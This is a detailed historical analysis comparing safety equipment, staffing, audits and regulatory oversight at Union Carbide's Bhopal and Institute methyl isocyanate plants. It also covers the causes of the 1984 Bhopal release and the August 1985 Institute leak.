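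The supervisor started them shortly after midnight, according to Union Carbide's report. The flow meter showed no flow, but the investigators later concluded that the solution had probably circulated. In Ayres and Rohatgi's account, the control room operator tried to start the scrubber but could not tell from there whether it was running. A second worker, who operated the scrubber, refused to go and look at the pump unless the supervisor came with him, and the supervisor declined.

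The scrubber's capacity matters more to the comparison than exactly when it started. Ayres and Rohatgi give its full capacity as about 8 tonnes of MIC an hour and its rated capacity as 86 kilograms an hour at 35°C, but they do not explain the difference. The smaller figure may describe routine vapour from the tanks, and the larger one may be the most that the caustic soda could neutralise.

Even at the higher rating of 8 tonnes an hour, the scrubber would have fallen well short of treating all the gas. Tyabji reports Union Carbide's estimate that about 24.5 tonnes of unreacted MIC and 11.8 tonnes of reaction products escaped, some 36 tonnes in about two hours. By this report's own arithmetic, the scrubber would have treated 16 tonnes in that time and let 20 through, or 8.5 if only the unreacted MIC is counted. At the lower rating, it would have treated less than 200 kilograms.

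These are best cases, because the gas was far hotter than the scrubber's designers had assumed and came out under great pressure. Union Carbide's investigators calculated that the pressure in the tank must have averaged 13.4 bar while it emptied, more than three times its design pressure. The reaction with caustic soda also gives off heat, and Ayres and Rohatgi think that much of the MIC would have left through the solution's overflow.

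The size of Institute's scrubber in 1984 is unknown. The $5 million refit increased the plant's capacity to destroy MIC, and the 1993–94 project upgraded the scrubber and the flare. These changes suggest that Union Carbide no longer thought the plant's capacity was large enough after seeing what a runaway reaction could do, though they do not prove that the 1984 scrubber was as inadequate as Bhopal's. Institute also had a much larger stock of MIC to protect against than Bhopal did.

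The flare tower mainly burned waste gas from the carbon monoxide unit, but it could also take gas from the MIC tanks, either directly or through the scrubber. On 2 December it was out of use because workers had removed a corroded length of pipe and not yet replaced it.

Engineers disagree about whether the flare's missing pipe made the disaster worse. Union Carbide's executives said that the flare should have burned off any escaping gas, and Macleod writes that a working flare could have greatly reduced the consequences or possibly prevented them. Ayres and Rohatgi argue that it was fortunate the flare couldn't be lit, because so large a flow would have exploded. A flare built for routine venting may not be able to burn 18 tonnes an hour safely, so the missing pipe is good evidence of poor maintenance but weaker evidence about what caused the deaths.

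The last defence was a water spray, meant to knock down small amounts of gas near the ground. It reached 12 to 15 metres, but the gas left the stack at 33 metres. A single jet could reach 35 metres if the others were off. Workers turned fire hoses on the scrubber at about 1 am. They also sprayed the mound over tank 610, where the water turned to steam. Ayres and Rohatgi note that the only remedy left by then was to cool the tank from outside, which the concrete around it made impossible. Institute's tanks were also underground.

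### Design faults and disabled equipment

In March 1985, Union Carbide attributed the release mainly to how its Indian subsidiary had run the plant. Its chairman, Warren Anderson, spoke of "a whole litany of non-standard operating procedures", the Los Angeles Times reported. The Loss Prevention Bulletin accepted that view, attributing the size of the release to the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures."

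The Indian government's scientists, led by S. Varadarajan, disagreed in a report submitted that December. According to a news item of the time reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education (1985), they blamed "insufficient caution in design, in choice of materials of construction and in instruments", and the lack of any quick way to dispose of unstable MIC. India's medical research council, the ICMR, cites the same report as finding both kinds of failure, including the prolonged bulk storage of 42 tonnes of MIC, the idle refrigeration and the malfunctioning neutralisation equipment.

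The complaint about materials may refer to carbon steel, which is cheaper than stainless steel. Bloch (2017) writes that a plant could in theory use carbon steel with MIC if nitrogen protected the steel from corrosion, which makes the nitrogen supply critical. At Bhopal the pumps for moving MIC were unreliable, so workers used nitrogen to push the liquid out of the tanks. Macleod reports that they diverted this nitrogen from the vents.

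*Rethinking Bhopal* criticizes the design more generally, using layer of protection analysis, a method introduced in 2001. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event will start, then reduces that estimate for each safeguard that works independently of the others. At Bhopal, refrigeration depended on the tank's circulation pump, as did sending contaminated liquid to the scrubber, to the spare tank or back for reprocessing. A failed pump and a reaction both made the tank warmer, so the temperature alarm could not show which had happened. The pump failed several times a year, so the analysis gives these safeguards no credit and predicts about one release in the plant's first ten years. Companies that use the method typically aim for about one in ten million years.

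That result depends heavily on hindsight, as *Rethinking Bhopal* acknowledges, and it probably goes a little too far, because vapour could reach the scrubber through the safety valve, as it did that night, whether or not the pump was running. But the analysis does undermine the idea that the plant was well designed and only neglect made it dangerous. If Institute's cooling and transfer pipes had the same layout, which is likely given where the design came from, its safeguards had the same weakness.

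The table separates the two kinds of difference. "Unknown" means the published descriptions of Institute's equipment date from after 1984 or give no size.

| System | Institute in 1984 | Bhopal's design | Bhopal on 2 December 1984 | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Batches of about 109 tonnes | Two storage tanks of 57 m³ each | 41 and 21 tonnes | Design, in Bhopal's favour |
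| Spare tank | Unknown | One | Nearly empty, not used | Faulty gauge at Bhopal |
| Coolant | Water-based brine | Freon, no water | Removed | Design, in Bhopal's favour |
| Refrigeration | MIC below 5°C, by Union Carbide's account | 30 tons, MIC near 0°C | Off since June, MIC at 15–20°C | Switched off |
| Temperature alarm | Part of a computerised system | Set to 11°C | Disconnected | Mostly switched off |
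| Pressure warning | Computerised alarms, details unknown | Gauge without an alarm | Rise taken for normal or a fault | Design |
| Leak detection | Probably sensors | Workers' eyes | Irritation at 11.30 pm | Design |
| Scrubber | Capacity unknown, increased in 1985 | 8 tonnes or 86 kg an hour, manual start from standby | On standby, started late | Too small by design, and not running |
| Flare | Capacity unknown | Mainly for other waste gas | Pipe missing | Dismantled |
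| Water spray | Unknown | Reached 12–15 metres | Too low for a 33-metre stack | Design |

The clearest difference in condition is that Bhopal had refrigeration and a temperature alarm but did not use them. The clearest difference in design is that Bhopal lacked automatic warnings. The evidence shows how badly Bhopal's equipment for destroying the gas would have performed, but it cannot show that Institute's was any better.

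### How the water got in

All of this concerns what happened after water entered tank 610. Union Carbide has argued that someone put the water there deliberately. If so, the condition of the equipment might seem irrelevant.

The company moved towards this position gradually. In March 1985 Anderson said that it had not used the word "sabotage" but that the event "could have been a deliberate action". Van Mynen suggested that a worker might have connected a hose to a water tap instead of the nitrogen tap next to it. His team had found such pairs of taps elsewhere in the plant, though not at tank 610. Another executive thought even this unlikely, because the taps had different colours, labels and sizes. (Macleod observes that about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars despite similar precautions.)

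Kalelkar (1988) made the full case for sabotage in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, presented at a chemical engineering conference that May. As CrimeTalk summarises the account, a disgruntled off-duty employee replaced a pressure gauge on the tank with a water hose, intending to spoil a batch of MIC but not to cause a disaster. The evidence was circumstantial: a missing gauge, a hose left running, apparently altered log sheets, and a commotion around the tea break. Everyone on shift disputed the theory, according to Macleod.

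Kalelkar's independence is also in doubt. Union Carbide commissioned the work from the consultancy Arthur D. Little, and CrimeTalk points out that Kalelkar had belonged to Union Carbide's own investigation team. A finding of sabotage might have reduced the company's liability. The plant's managers were more cautious a year after the leak. In the newspaper report *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, one said he could find no explanation other than sabotage, while his superior, the works manager Jagannathan Mukund, said that attaching a hose "would have been easy" but that there was "no direct evidence" of sabotage.

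The Indian government's scientists adopted the usual explanation, that the water came from the pipe washing. This explanation also has difficulties, because the water would have had to travel a long way, get past the valves in between, and rise about 7 metres with little pressure behind it. Two months later, investigators drilled into the connecting pipe at its lowest point and found no water. However, hot gas from the tank could have cleared the pipe, and some of its joints leaked.

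An earlier problem gives the pipe-washing theory some support. Workers had tried and failed to pressurise tank 610 with nitrogen on 30 November and 1 December, so the nitrogen must have been escaping. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, water probably entered the tank by the same route. That makes an accident more plausible than Kalelkar's account allows, though it does not identify which valve was open.

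Macleod describes another possibility, in which water and other contaminants, perhaps including caustic soda from the scrubber, seeped into the tank during the six weeks it stood unused. Union Carbide's chemists reproduced the residue by adding all the water at once, but this does not rule out that the same mixture formed more slowly. Inspectors from the parent company had warned in 1982 that material from the scrubber might contaminate a tank.

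The evidence is probably too poor now to settle whether the disaster was an accident or sabotage. The Los Angeles Times article *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster* reports that Van Mynen himself said his team could not interview the workers promptly. An accident seems more likely because it requires only leaking valves and poor maintenance, for which there is plenty of evidence, rather than an unidentified culprit.

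Who started the reaction at Bhopal matters less to the comparison with Institute than Union Carbide suggested. The company argued that no safety system can guard against a malicious act, but refrigeration slows a reaction whoever started it. It is also unclear whether Institute was better protected against a hose being connected to the wrong pipe. By about 1992 it had a separate nitrogen supply to prevent cross-contamination, but that may have been one of the later additions.

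How fast the water entered matters more. If someone ran in half a tonne or more within an hour, cooling could only have slowed the reaction and given the staff time to act. If the water seeped in over weeks, a working refrigeration plant could easily have removed the heat, and daily samples might have revealed the contamination long before 2 December. In that case, running the tank to Institute's standard would very probably have prevented the disaster.

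### What Institute's equipment would have prevented

If the same 450 to 900 kilograms of water had entered a tank at Institute in a single evening in 1984, the MIC would have been at 5°C or below, so it would have reacted much more slowly at first. The tank's temperature would have been steady beforehand, so a rise of several degrees would have stood out to a temperature alarm. The staff would probably have had hours to respond, while the workers at Bhopal had minutes once they understood what was happening.

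Institute's larger stock might have helped at this stage. The same amount of heat would have warmed 109 tonnes of MIC by only about 20 to 35 degrees, on the same assumption about how much heat MIC absorbs. If the MIC had started below 5°C, it might not have boiled.

The staff would still have had to use that time to keep the tank cold, move the liquid elsewhere or use it up. Using it up was feasible if the tank stayed stable for long enough, since workers at Bhopal had turned all the MIC left at the plant into pesticide by 22 December 1984. The staff could not have stopped the reaction by adding a chemical, because even after the disaster neither Union Carbide nor the German company Bayer, which also made MIC, definitely knew of one that would work.

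If they had failed, there is little reason to think Institute's scrubber and flare would have contained the gas. More than twice as much MIC would have been available to react, and the plant had less capacity to destroy MIC than it did after the refit. OSHA, however, concluded in early 1985 that the "redundant safety systems" at American plants handling MIC would prevent a substantial release, the Los Angeles Times article *Firms Linked to Methyl Isocyanate Fined* reported. But such systems prevent a release only if they are independent of each other and large enough to handle a runaway reaction, and Union Carbide was then spending $5 million to improve those at Institute.

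Ayres and Rohatgi report that Bayer's German plants had better protection, because they could divert a massive leak into an area that workers could flood with water to neutralise the gas quickly. Ayres and Rohatgi also recommend smaller tanks or a much larger scrubber, and an interlock to stop anyone from disconnecting the scrubber or the refrigeration while the tanks held MIC. Institute's main advantage over Bhopal was that its staff kept the cooling running, and an interlock would have required Bhopal to do the same.

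## Staff, audits and inspectors at the two plants

No device at Bhopal stopped managers from switching off the refrigeration, so the safety of the MIC depended on the people who ran the plant and on whoever checked their decisions. By December 1984 the MIC unit had half the crew Union Carbide recommended, and the parent company had apparently not sent a safety team for two and a half years.

### Crews and training

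In the early days of Bhopal's MIC unit, operators needed a science degree or an engineering diploma. Union Carbide also trained 40 of its subsidiary's employees at Institute. According to Peterson, they included the unit's first managers and supervisors. Warren Woomer, the American who supervised that training, later became works manager at Bhopal. He left in 1982 and said he was the last American to work for Union Carbide India.

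By then most of the original MIC operators had resigned. The trained managers and supervisors began to leave as the plant's prospects declined, and Peterson writes that less-skilled people replaced them. A new operator could now start after eight weeks of training. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the plant gave trainees complex tasks. It also quotes the plant's former medical officer, Kumkum Modwel, who called the operation "a case study in how not to do things". Modwel left in 1982, so she was describing the years when the plant was better staffed.

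Union Carbide had recommended three supervisors and twelve workers for each shift in the MIC unit, but its subsidiary cut that to one supervisor and six workers. According to *Bhopal Lives* (Mehta, 1996), the maintenance crew went from six people to two around the time the refrigeration was turned off.

The unions said the staff cuts went too far, and they had the better argument. Low production seemed to justify a smaller workforce because making less MIC takes fewer people, but the work of monitoring it depends on how much is in the tanks. The Bhopal unit was storing about 62 tonnes on 2 December, although it was not making any.

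The cuts may have mattered that evening. In the usual account, the worker flushing the pipes noticed that water wasn't coming out of one or two of the drain valves, so he stopped and reported it. His superior, an operations supervisor, told him to carry on. A maintenance supervisor would have been more likely to ask whether anyone had sealed off the section with a slip blind. That would have mattered only if the pipe washing was the source of the water, which is still disputed. But a larger crew would have helped whatever the cause, because someone could have checked the tank while others searched for the small leak.

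Riots broke out in Bhopal on 31 October after the assassination of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and the city imposed a curfew for several weeks. The plant had trouble getting its second- and third-shift workers in and out for much of November, so it probably turned less of its MIC into pesticide than the managers had planned.

In the New York case, Union Carbide argued that the Bhopal staff were well trained. Woomer swore that more than 1,000 employees had trained entirely at Bhopal, that each had lengthy instruction, and that time at Institute was a very small part of the total. He was well placed to know about the plant up to 1982, but he could not vouch from his own experience for staff who arrived after he left.

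The evidence about Institute covers training and supervision but not crew sizes for the MIC unit. Coppock's *Communicating Corporate Disaster* reports that at a public meeting in August 1985, a Union Carbide employee accused the company of running the plant with undertrained people. A year later, the same employee thought a new training programme had made the plant safer.

OSHA's inspectors found similar problems when they inspected five of Institute's 18 process units, starting in September 1985. First-line supervisors were responsible for day-to-day safety, but the company neither required them to take basic safety training nor held them accountable for the results. In *Statement by the U.S. Department of Labor Secretary William E. Brock*, Brock (1986) complained that workers without respirators had to sniff the air for phosgene after an alarm. This was little better than the practice at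 Bhopal, where workers relied on stinging eyes to detect MIC.

Institute's MIC crews were probably still more experienced than Bhopal's. The Institute plant was not about to close, and it stood in a valley with more than a dozen other chemical sites, so its managers could presumably find trained operators nearby. Bhopal had little other chemical industry, and the people Union Carbide had trained for the MIC unit there had good reason to look for work elsewhere.

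### What Union Carbide found at Bhopal in 1982

The plaintiffs in New York could identify three safety audits of the Bhopal plant by Union Carbide's employees, in 1979, in the autumn of 1980, and in May 1982. Three American employees carried out the third, a fairly extensive audit called an Operational Safety Survey. Mehta reports that they found 61 problems, 30 of them major. They wrote of possible "serious personnel exposure".

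The survey followed two accidents that winter. On 24 December 1981 a valve malfunctioned and splashed phosgene on a maintenance worker named Ashraf, who died within three days. On 9 February 1982 a pump seal failed, and at least 25 employees went to hospital. Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large corporations, counted four serious accidents between December 1981 and October 1982, including these two. Gas put two more workers in hospital in 1983.

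Keenan notes that reports of the 1981 death went to Union Carbide's management in the United States. The plaintiffs said that the accident report had called for staff from Institute to do more training at Bhopal. Union Carbide replied that it had only received a copy, and that fixing the plant's problems was the plant's job. In March 1985, its executives said that the parent company had not known of the problems at Bhopal. That could have been true only of the later problems, such as the idle refrigeration.

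The company gave the same answer about the 1982 survey. Woomer said that the American team had come at the request of the subsidiary, Union Carbide India (UCIL), and not to police it, and that follow-up "rested exclusively with UCIL plant management". The plaintiffs did not contest his account of the survey's purpose. In effect, the parent told the plant's managers what was wrong and left them to decide whether they had fixed it.

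Several of the worst faults on the night of the leak, including the idle refrigeration and the flare's missing pipe, did not exist in May 1982, so the plant would have been in poor condition by December 1984 even if it had fixed all 61 problems. Critics often cite those problems as a warning that the company ignored, but the dates suggest a somewhat different failure. Union Carbide needed to send another team in 1984, and the plaintiffs, who had every reason to look for a later visit, did not list one.

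Union Carbide pointed out that the three American audits were a tiny share of the thousands the plant carried out itself. On paper, the Indian system was thorough. A safety and medical department of 31 people had to audit every department daily. Each operating unit had to check its safety equipment weekly and fill in a checklist monthly, and the MIC unit had a safety committee that met every month.

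The refrigeration was off during more than twenty of those weekly checks. The checks could not have helped much, because the plant's managers had turned the refrigeration off on purpose and would have learned nothing new from a checklist. An internal audit can find a forgotten valve or a worn seal. To challenge a decision by the managers, an auditor has to report to someone above them, and at Bhopal that meant an inspector from the parent company or the government.

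The same weakness let a bad working practice become routine. The workers had stopped using the MIC transfer pumps because, according to *Rethinking Bhopal*, each pump's seals leaked about once every 24 days. They moved the liquid with nitrogen pressure instead, which required closing the tanks' vent valves, and air got into the vent pipes. The pipes rusted, the rust turned MIC vapour into solid trimer, and the trimer blocked the pipes. The workers then flushed the pipes with water.

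If that reconstruction is right, the plant was regularly putting water into MIC pipework to clear a blockage that its own workaround had caused. Each step solved the workers' immediate problem. An outside engineer who asked why the pipes needed washing might have traced the blockage back to the pumps.

### The Institute survey of September 1984

Union Carbide's managers received the survey of Institute's MIC unit less than twelve weeks before the Bhopal disaster. The surveyors classed a runaway reaction set off by cooling water as one of two major concerns, and wrote that the staff's response might not be "timely or effective enough to prevent catastrophic failure of the tank".

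The public learned of this early in 1985, when Henry Waxman released the memo. Waxman, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, chaired the House subcommittee on health and the environment. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils* (1985), he said that Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, had told the subcommittee after Bhopal that he couldn't imagine such a thing happening. The company's safety staff had described such an accident in writing three months before the Bhopal leak.

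The company replied at news conferences in West Virginia and Connecticut. Its director of health, safety and environment, Jackson Browning, said that the danger at Institute "was in no way imminent" and that a simple change in procedures had removed it. Officials described the survey as a "devil's advocate" exercise, in which safety staff imagine the worst. Nobody had sent the findings to Bhopal. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat*, Browning said there was no reason to, because Bhopal didn't use the cooling system that could leak water into the tanks.

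The first part of that reply is reasonable. A good safety survey should include unlikely disasters, and if a company punishes its surveyors for reporting them, the surveyors will soon stop. If the managers at Institute closed off the water's route within weeks, the survey worked there.

The explanation about Bhopal is weaker. Bhopal's tanks did use Freon, but the surveyors were worried about a leak in the condenser above the still. A flow diagram of the Bhopal plant in *Rethinking Bhopal* shows the same condenser, draining into the storage tanks through the same kind of pipe. This suggests Bhopal had the flaw too, although it can't have caused the disaster in the way the surveyors described, because the still had been idle since October.

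Browning's answer also leaves out the more useful half of the surveyors' warning, that if water got into a tank by any route, the people on duty might not be able to save the tank. That applied at least as much to Bhopal, which had a smaller crew than the company recommended, no automatic pressure alarm and warm MIC. A copy of the survey would have given the managers there a reason to ask how they would respond to a contaminated tank.

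Sending the survey to Bhopal might not have prevented the leak, because the managers there had already decided to ignore their manual's instruction to keep the MIC cold. But sending it would have taken little effort, and Union Carbide had only two plants that made MIC. The company treated its subsidiary as a separate business that bought designs and training from it, and under that arrangement it was apparently nobody's job to pass on a warning the subsidiary hadn't asked for.

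### Inspectors in Madhya Pradesh

The state government was responsible for enforcing India's factory law at Bhopal. Union Carbide said in the New York case that the Indian authorities had audited the plant's safety and made recommendations. The company had an interest in saying so, because the Indian government was suing it and would look worse if its own inspectors had seen the plant's condition.

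Those inspectors didn't change how the Bhopal plant ran in 1984. After a death and three more serious accidents in less than a year, the company cut its crews and kept operating. No official made it restore the refrigeration during the five months before the leak. The state had courted the plant from the start, and a legal power to inspect is of little use if the government is reluctant to act against a valued employer, or if the inspector doesn't know that warm MIC is dangerous.

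Meanwhile, another part of the same government was making the danger worse. Poor families had built huts on vacant land around the plant, much of it state-owned. In April 1984 the state gave them certificates of ownership, each for about 50 square metres. Peterson lists several motives, including winning votes at the next election and protecting the settlers from people who posed as landlords and extorted rent. By then officials also thought the settlers could not be moved.

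Union Carbide India tried to evict squatters from what was meant to be a buffer zone, but local politicians sided with the squatters and blocked the evictions, according to the petroleum engineering magazine JPT. The company deserves some credit for trying, but it had chosen to add an MIC unit on a site inside the city.

### OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency

In December 1984 and January 1985, soon after the Bhopal disaster, OSHA inspected the five American plants that made or used MIC, in West Virginia, Georgia, New York, Louisiana and Texas. It fined two of them. Union Carbide's plant at Woodbine, Georgia, had to pay $1,280 because badly placed and poorly maintained valves on its MIC tanks could have kept escaping gas from reaching the scrubber. The chemical company FMC was fined $2,920 for its plant at Middleport, New York, where a 42,000-gallon storage tank, nearly three times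 the size of those at Bhopal, lacked adequate backup systems. A month before the disaster, a 40-gallon MIC spill at Middleport had exposed 11 pupils and teachers at a nearby elementary school to irritating fumes.

OSHA did not fine Institute. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agency found the plant met federal standards and praised all five plants for "generally rigorous adherence" to them. OSHA called the chance of a similar disaster in the United States "extremely remote". It mainly asked Institute for automatic monitors and alarms that could detect MIC leaks in remote parts of the plant.

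This verdict deserves little weight for several reasons. Institute's MIC unit was shut down during those visits, so the inspectors could examine the equipment but could not watch a crew run it. Meeting federal standards also proved little, because no standard existed for some of the hazards at Institute, as OSHA acknowledged when it made its recommendations in 1986. The previous September, the company's own surveyors had doubted that the staff could save a tank. Union Carbide said it had fixed the particular route by which water could enter, but it had not yet finished refitting the unit.

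Later in 1985, OSHA's inspectors returned to Institute after another leak and reached a far harsher conclusion, which came with a record fine. According to a summary by the journalists' organisation IRE, The New York Times blamed the Bhopal disaster on deficiencies in management, training, equipment and emergency procedures, and found similar ones at several plants in the United States.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law, found 28 leaks of MIC between 1980 and 1984 in Institute's safety records. It said the leaks totaled hundreds of pounds, including 840 pounds (about 380 kilograms) from one spill. Browning said the 840-pound figure was wrong because someone had misidentified the pipe that burst. If he was right, most of the EPA's total should be subtracted, since "hundreds" suggests less than a thousand pounds. An EPA spokesman said the leaks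 were not of the Bhopal type.

The law required a company to report any leak of more than one pound, and failing to do so carried a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Browning said none of the other 27 leaks was serious enough to report. He may have been right about most of them, because 28 leaks in five years at a plant of that size could easily include many very small ones.

The more worrying point is that the EPA was counting them only after Bhopal. For five years, the agency had relied on Union Carbide to decide which of its own leaks the government should hear about. The records weren't necessarily complete either. OSHA later accused the company of leaving 128 injuries off Institute's official log for 1983 to 1985, some of them from inhaling chemicals. (At Bhopal the concealment ran the other way. JPT reports that workers who mistrusted their managers covered up near misses.)

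Waxman complained that the EPA had "no idea what is coming from these plants" but still told the public the plants were safe. The agency's own staff were also concerned. A federal report in February 1985 concluded that people in the Kanawha Valley faced serious health risks from chemicals and that existing pollution laws could not protect them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *West Virginia Warned of Chemical Threat* (1985). The report listed MIC from Institute as a major source of air pollutants.

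### What the neighbours knew

For months before the leak, lawyers and journalists in Bhopal warned that the plant could endanger people nearby. Mehta writes that the company called these fears "absolutely baseless". The company had no grounds for that much confidence, because its own American surveyors had already listed 30 major problems.

Most of the people in the huts had no way to find out more. Bhopal had about 900,000 people in 1984, up from about 300,000 when the plant opened, but only roughly 10,000 telephones, most of them in government offices. It had 1,800 hospital beds and 300 doctors. When people began to smell gas at about 1 am, nobody had told them what to do. A siren would have woken some of them earlier, but they still would not have known which way to go.

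There was no proper evacuation, and the police were poorly organised. A retired army officer who managed a nearby factory called the commander of an engineer unit, whose soldiers moved the factory's workers out at about 3 am and then began taking residents to hospital. The doctors who treated the victims asked the company's medical officers about the gas, but they got little specific information and were told that MIC was less dangerous than it was. The American embassy in New Delhi also telephoned frantically for information, and the State Department sent for an EPA chemical engineer, according to Scientific American's *Bhopal at 30* (2014).

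Institute was smaller and richer than Bhopal, but its residents also had reasons to feel that the plant was not run with them in mind. Most of them were black, and Union Carbide had begun hiring black workers there only a few years earlier. In other towns along the valley, some residents worked at the local chemical plant and could explain what went on inside. Coppock writes that Institute had no such residents and that people there still resented the old hiring policy. West Virginia State College, which began as a college for black teachers, stood next to the plant.

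After December 1984, people living near the Institute plant were better able to get answers than those in Bhopal. They had newspapers that covered the industry closely, a congressman who asked Anderson about the memo, and their own group, People Concerned About MIC. A survey of valley residents in the autumn of 1985 found that they were generally well informed about the chemical industry but did not entirely trust what the companies told them. Before the disaster they had much less information. The Charleston journalist Mike Tony notes that Congress did not pass a general law requiring companies to report the hazardous chemicals they stored until 1986. Institute residents learned of the September 1984 survey only when Waxman released it.

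Institute's emergency services were clearly better than Bhopal's. Kanawha County had an emergency office with a siren at Institute, and by August 1985 the plant had a computer program to predict where a gas cloud would drift. The roads out of town were a weakness. The town got an extra evacuation route only after the leak that month, and some residents still wanted another ramp to the interstate highway. A leak on a weekday, with the college full of students, would have been much harder to manage than one on a Sunday morning.

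### How much stronger was American oversight?

American regulators had advantages over those in Madhya Pradesh. They could send inspectors to five plants within two months, and the law allowed prison sentences for hiding a leak. When a congressman obtained an internal memo, the company had to explain it publicly the next day. Without that pressure, Union Carbide would probably not have refitted its MIC unit at Institute before restarting it.

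Almost all of this happened after the Bhopal disaster had killed thousands of people. There is little sign that, before December 1984, federal inspectors were the reason Institute stored its MIC more safely than Bhopal. The EPA had not counted the leaks, and OSHA found fault with the MIC tanks at Woodbine and Middleport only after the disaster prompted it to inspect them. If Union Carbide's managers at Institute had switched off the refrigeration in June 1984 to save electricity, it is unclear whether any federal official would have noticed.

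The parent company itself probably would have. It was still surveying Institute in 1984, and its managers there acted on at least one finding, but it sent no team to Bhopal that year. This was the most important difference in oversight between the two plants before the disaster, and it had little to do with Indian law. Union Carbide owned a majority of the Indian company and had sent teams to Bhopal three times before, so it could have sent another.

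## The August 1985 leak at Institute and the plant's later record

When Union Carbide presented its findings on Bhopal in March 1985, its safety director, Jackson Browning, told reporters of the Institute plant, "It can't happen here." Jayaprakash's *The Crime of Union Carbide 04* quotes Browning's account of what would happen if as much water got into a tank at Institute as at Bhopal. The MIC would start below 5°C, and a high-temperature alarm would alert the operators within an hour. They would turn up the refrigeration and, if that failed, pump the liquid at up to 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) an hour into a scrubber that would destroy it. If the pumping failed too, the safety valve would open after four or five hours, and the scrubber and flare could handle the gas.

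This was a serious argument, because pumping out a full batch of 240,000 pounds at that rate takes four hours, just within the time Browning allowed. That rate may apply only to the plant after its 1985 refit, which added capacity to destroy MIC. But most of the steps depend on an operator noticing the temperature, believing the reading and acting quickly. In September 1984, Union Carbide's surveyors doubted that the staff would respond in time.

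Some neighbours were also doubtful. The security director of the college beside the plant told Time (1984) that the town had no evacuation plan and had never held a drill. A plant spokesman conceded that a full evacuation would cause a massive traffic jam, but he thought the plant's safety features made an evacuation very unlikely.

The EPA spent about six months checking the MIC unit. Rick Horner, an EPA safety engineer, called the review a "complete cradle-to-grave analysis", and Scientific American reports that both the agency and the company were convinced they had done everything possible to make MIC safe there. The review did not cover the aldicarb unit right beside the MIC unit. It was reasonable to start with MIC, which had just killed thousands of people, but Union Carbide had only begun making aldicarb in that unit in May 1985, so the staff had less experience with that process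 than with any other at the plant.

### How a disused reactor overheated

Union Carbide bought aldicarb oxime, which reacts with MIC to form aldicarb, from another company, Allied. Until 1985 it shipped MIC from Institute to its plant at Woodbine, Georgia, and combined the two there. Coppock writes that the company moved this step to Institute so that it would no longer have to ship MIC. (The National Research Council dates aldicarb production at Institute to 1976, but the later date looks right because the company itself gave it in August 1985 and Woodbine still had MIC tanks when OSHA visited that winter.) The move took a dangerous chemical off the railways and roads, but it also brought a new process to Institute, which the company put in a small old unit built for another purpose while it prepared a larger one.

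On 1 August, workers piped the solvent methylene chloride into the aldicarb reactor and then added the oxime. A faulty flow meter let in too much. To remove the surplus, engineers laid a temporary pipeline to a 5,000-gallon (about 19,000-litre) glass-lined reactor that the plant had not used since 1984, and pumped the solution into it.

A reactor is a poor storage tank because it is built to be heated. This one had a steam jacket, and from 1 August steam was flowing into the jacket without the operators' knowledge. Methylene chloride boils at 40°C and the oxime at 210°C, so the solvent boiled off and condensed in two connected vessels. The share of oxime in the reactor rose from 38% to 81%. The boiling solvent had carried heat away and kept the mixture fairly cool, but this unplanned safeguard was lost as the solvent ran low.

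On 7 August, operators tried to pump the solution back. After two and a half hours the pump seemed to be moving nothing, so they switched it off and assumed the vessel was empty. About 500 gallons (1,900 litres) remained in the curved bottom, too little for the level indicators to register. Steam kept heating it for four more days. The control room computer could have displayed the temperature, but an operator had to call up the display for that vessel, and nobody had a reason to do so because they thought it was empty.

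According to the company's reconstruction, the liquid reached about 150°C on the morning of Sunday 11 August and the oxime began to decompose, giving off heat and gas. At 9.24 or 9.25 am a safety valve opened, and gas rushed through the scrubber towards the flare. Seconds later other relief devices opened. Some of the material went straight into the air through a rupture disc, a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure, and some escaped through three failed gaskets. White fumes filled the control room and trapped five operators and their foreman, who could not see the panels in front of them. The eruption ended at 9.32 am, and rescuers led the six men out a minute later.

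The Los Angeles Times reported in *Equipment, Human Error Blamed in Carbide Leak* that Union Carbide blamed equipment failure and human error. That explanation is accurate, but it somewhat understates the responsibility of the people who had earlier decided to keep a reactive chemical in a vessel with a steam supply. The operators made a natural mistake about a vessel whose gauges could not show its actual condition. Thad Epps, a company spokesman, conceded that steam would probably never have reached the oxime in an ordinary storage tank.

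### The warning that came too late

The shift supervisor had a new $80,000 computer program to predict where a gas cloud would drift. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Carbide Leak Tied to Storing Gas in Steam Vessel*, the company had entered data for only three chemicals: MIC, phosgene and chlorine. The supervisor did not know what had escaped, so he used MIC as a stand-in. The program predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant, but it drifted into a residential area and across the river to a shopping centre, and enveloped golfers on a nearby course.

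Union Carbide and the program's maker both said that the right data might have given a better forecast. The lack of that data may not have been the main problem, because MIC is more toxic than the oxime, and a forecast for MIC should have tended to exaggerate the area in danger. The supervisor also could not know how much was escaping, and the air was nearly still at first, before light and variable winds spread the cloud. A prediction based on such poor information was a weak reason to delay a warning.

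The company gave three versions of when it called the county. Its first press release put the leak at 9.35 am and said that the plant had notified the county within about five minutes. The next day the company put the leak at 9.24 and the call at 9.44. Coppock, who interviewed Epps in 1987, writes that an error in the plant's telephone log had produced the 9.44 time and that the call came at 9.35.

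That correction may be right, but it doesn't fit what Epps said that week. He said the supervisor first concentrated on rescuing the six workers, reassessed the situation after about 19 minutes because the wind had changed, and only then decided to alert the county. A call after 11 minutes would have come before that reassessment. The plant may have called at 9.35 for ambulances and given a proper warning later. Coppock does write that the first call asked for an ambulance and did not suggest that the public needed to do anything.

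The volunteer fire chief sounded the siren at about 10 am, 36 minutes after the leak began, according to Time's *Under a Noxious Cloud of Fear* (1985). By then the eruption had been over for nearly half an hour. Staff of the local congressman, Bob Wise, went to 254 households near the plant and found that more than half had learned of the leak by seeing or smelling it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Carbide Halting Output of Pesticide in Gas Leak*. More than a fifth said they had noticed something wrong before 9.24, the recorded start of the leak. That time comes from the plant's alarm, so those residents may have misjudged the hour, or some vapour may have escaped before the safety valve opened.

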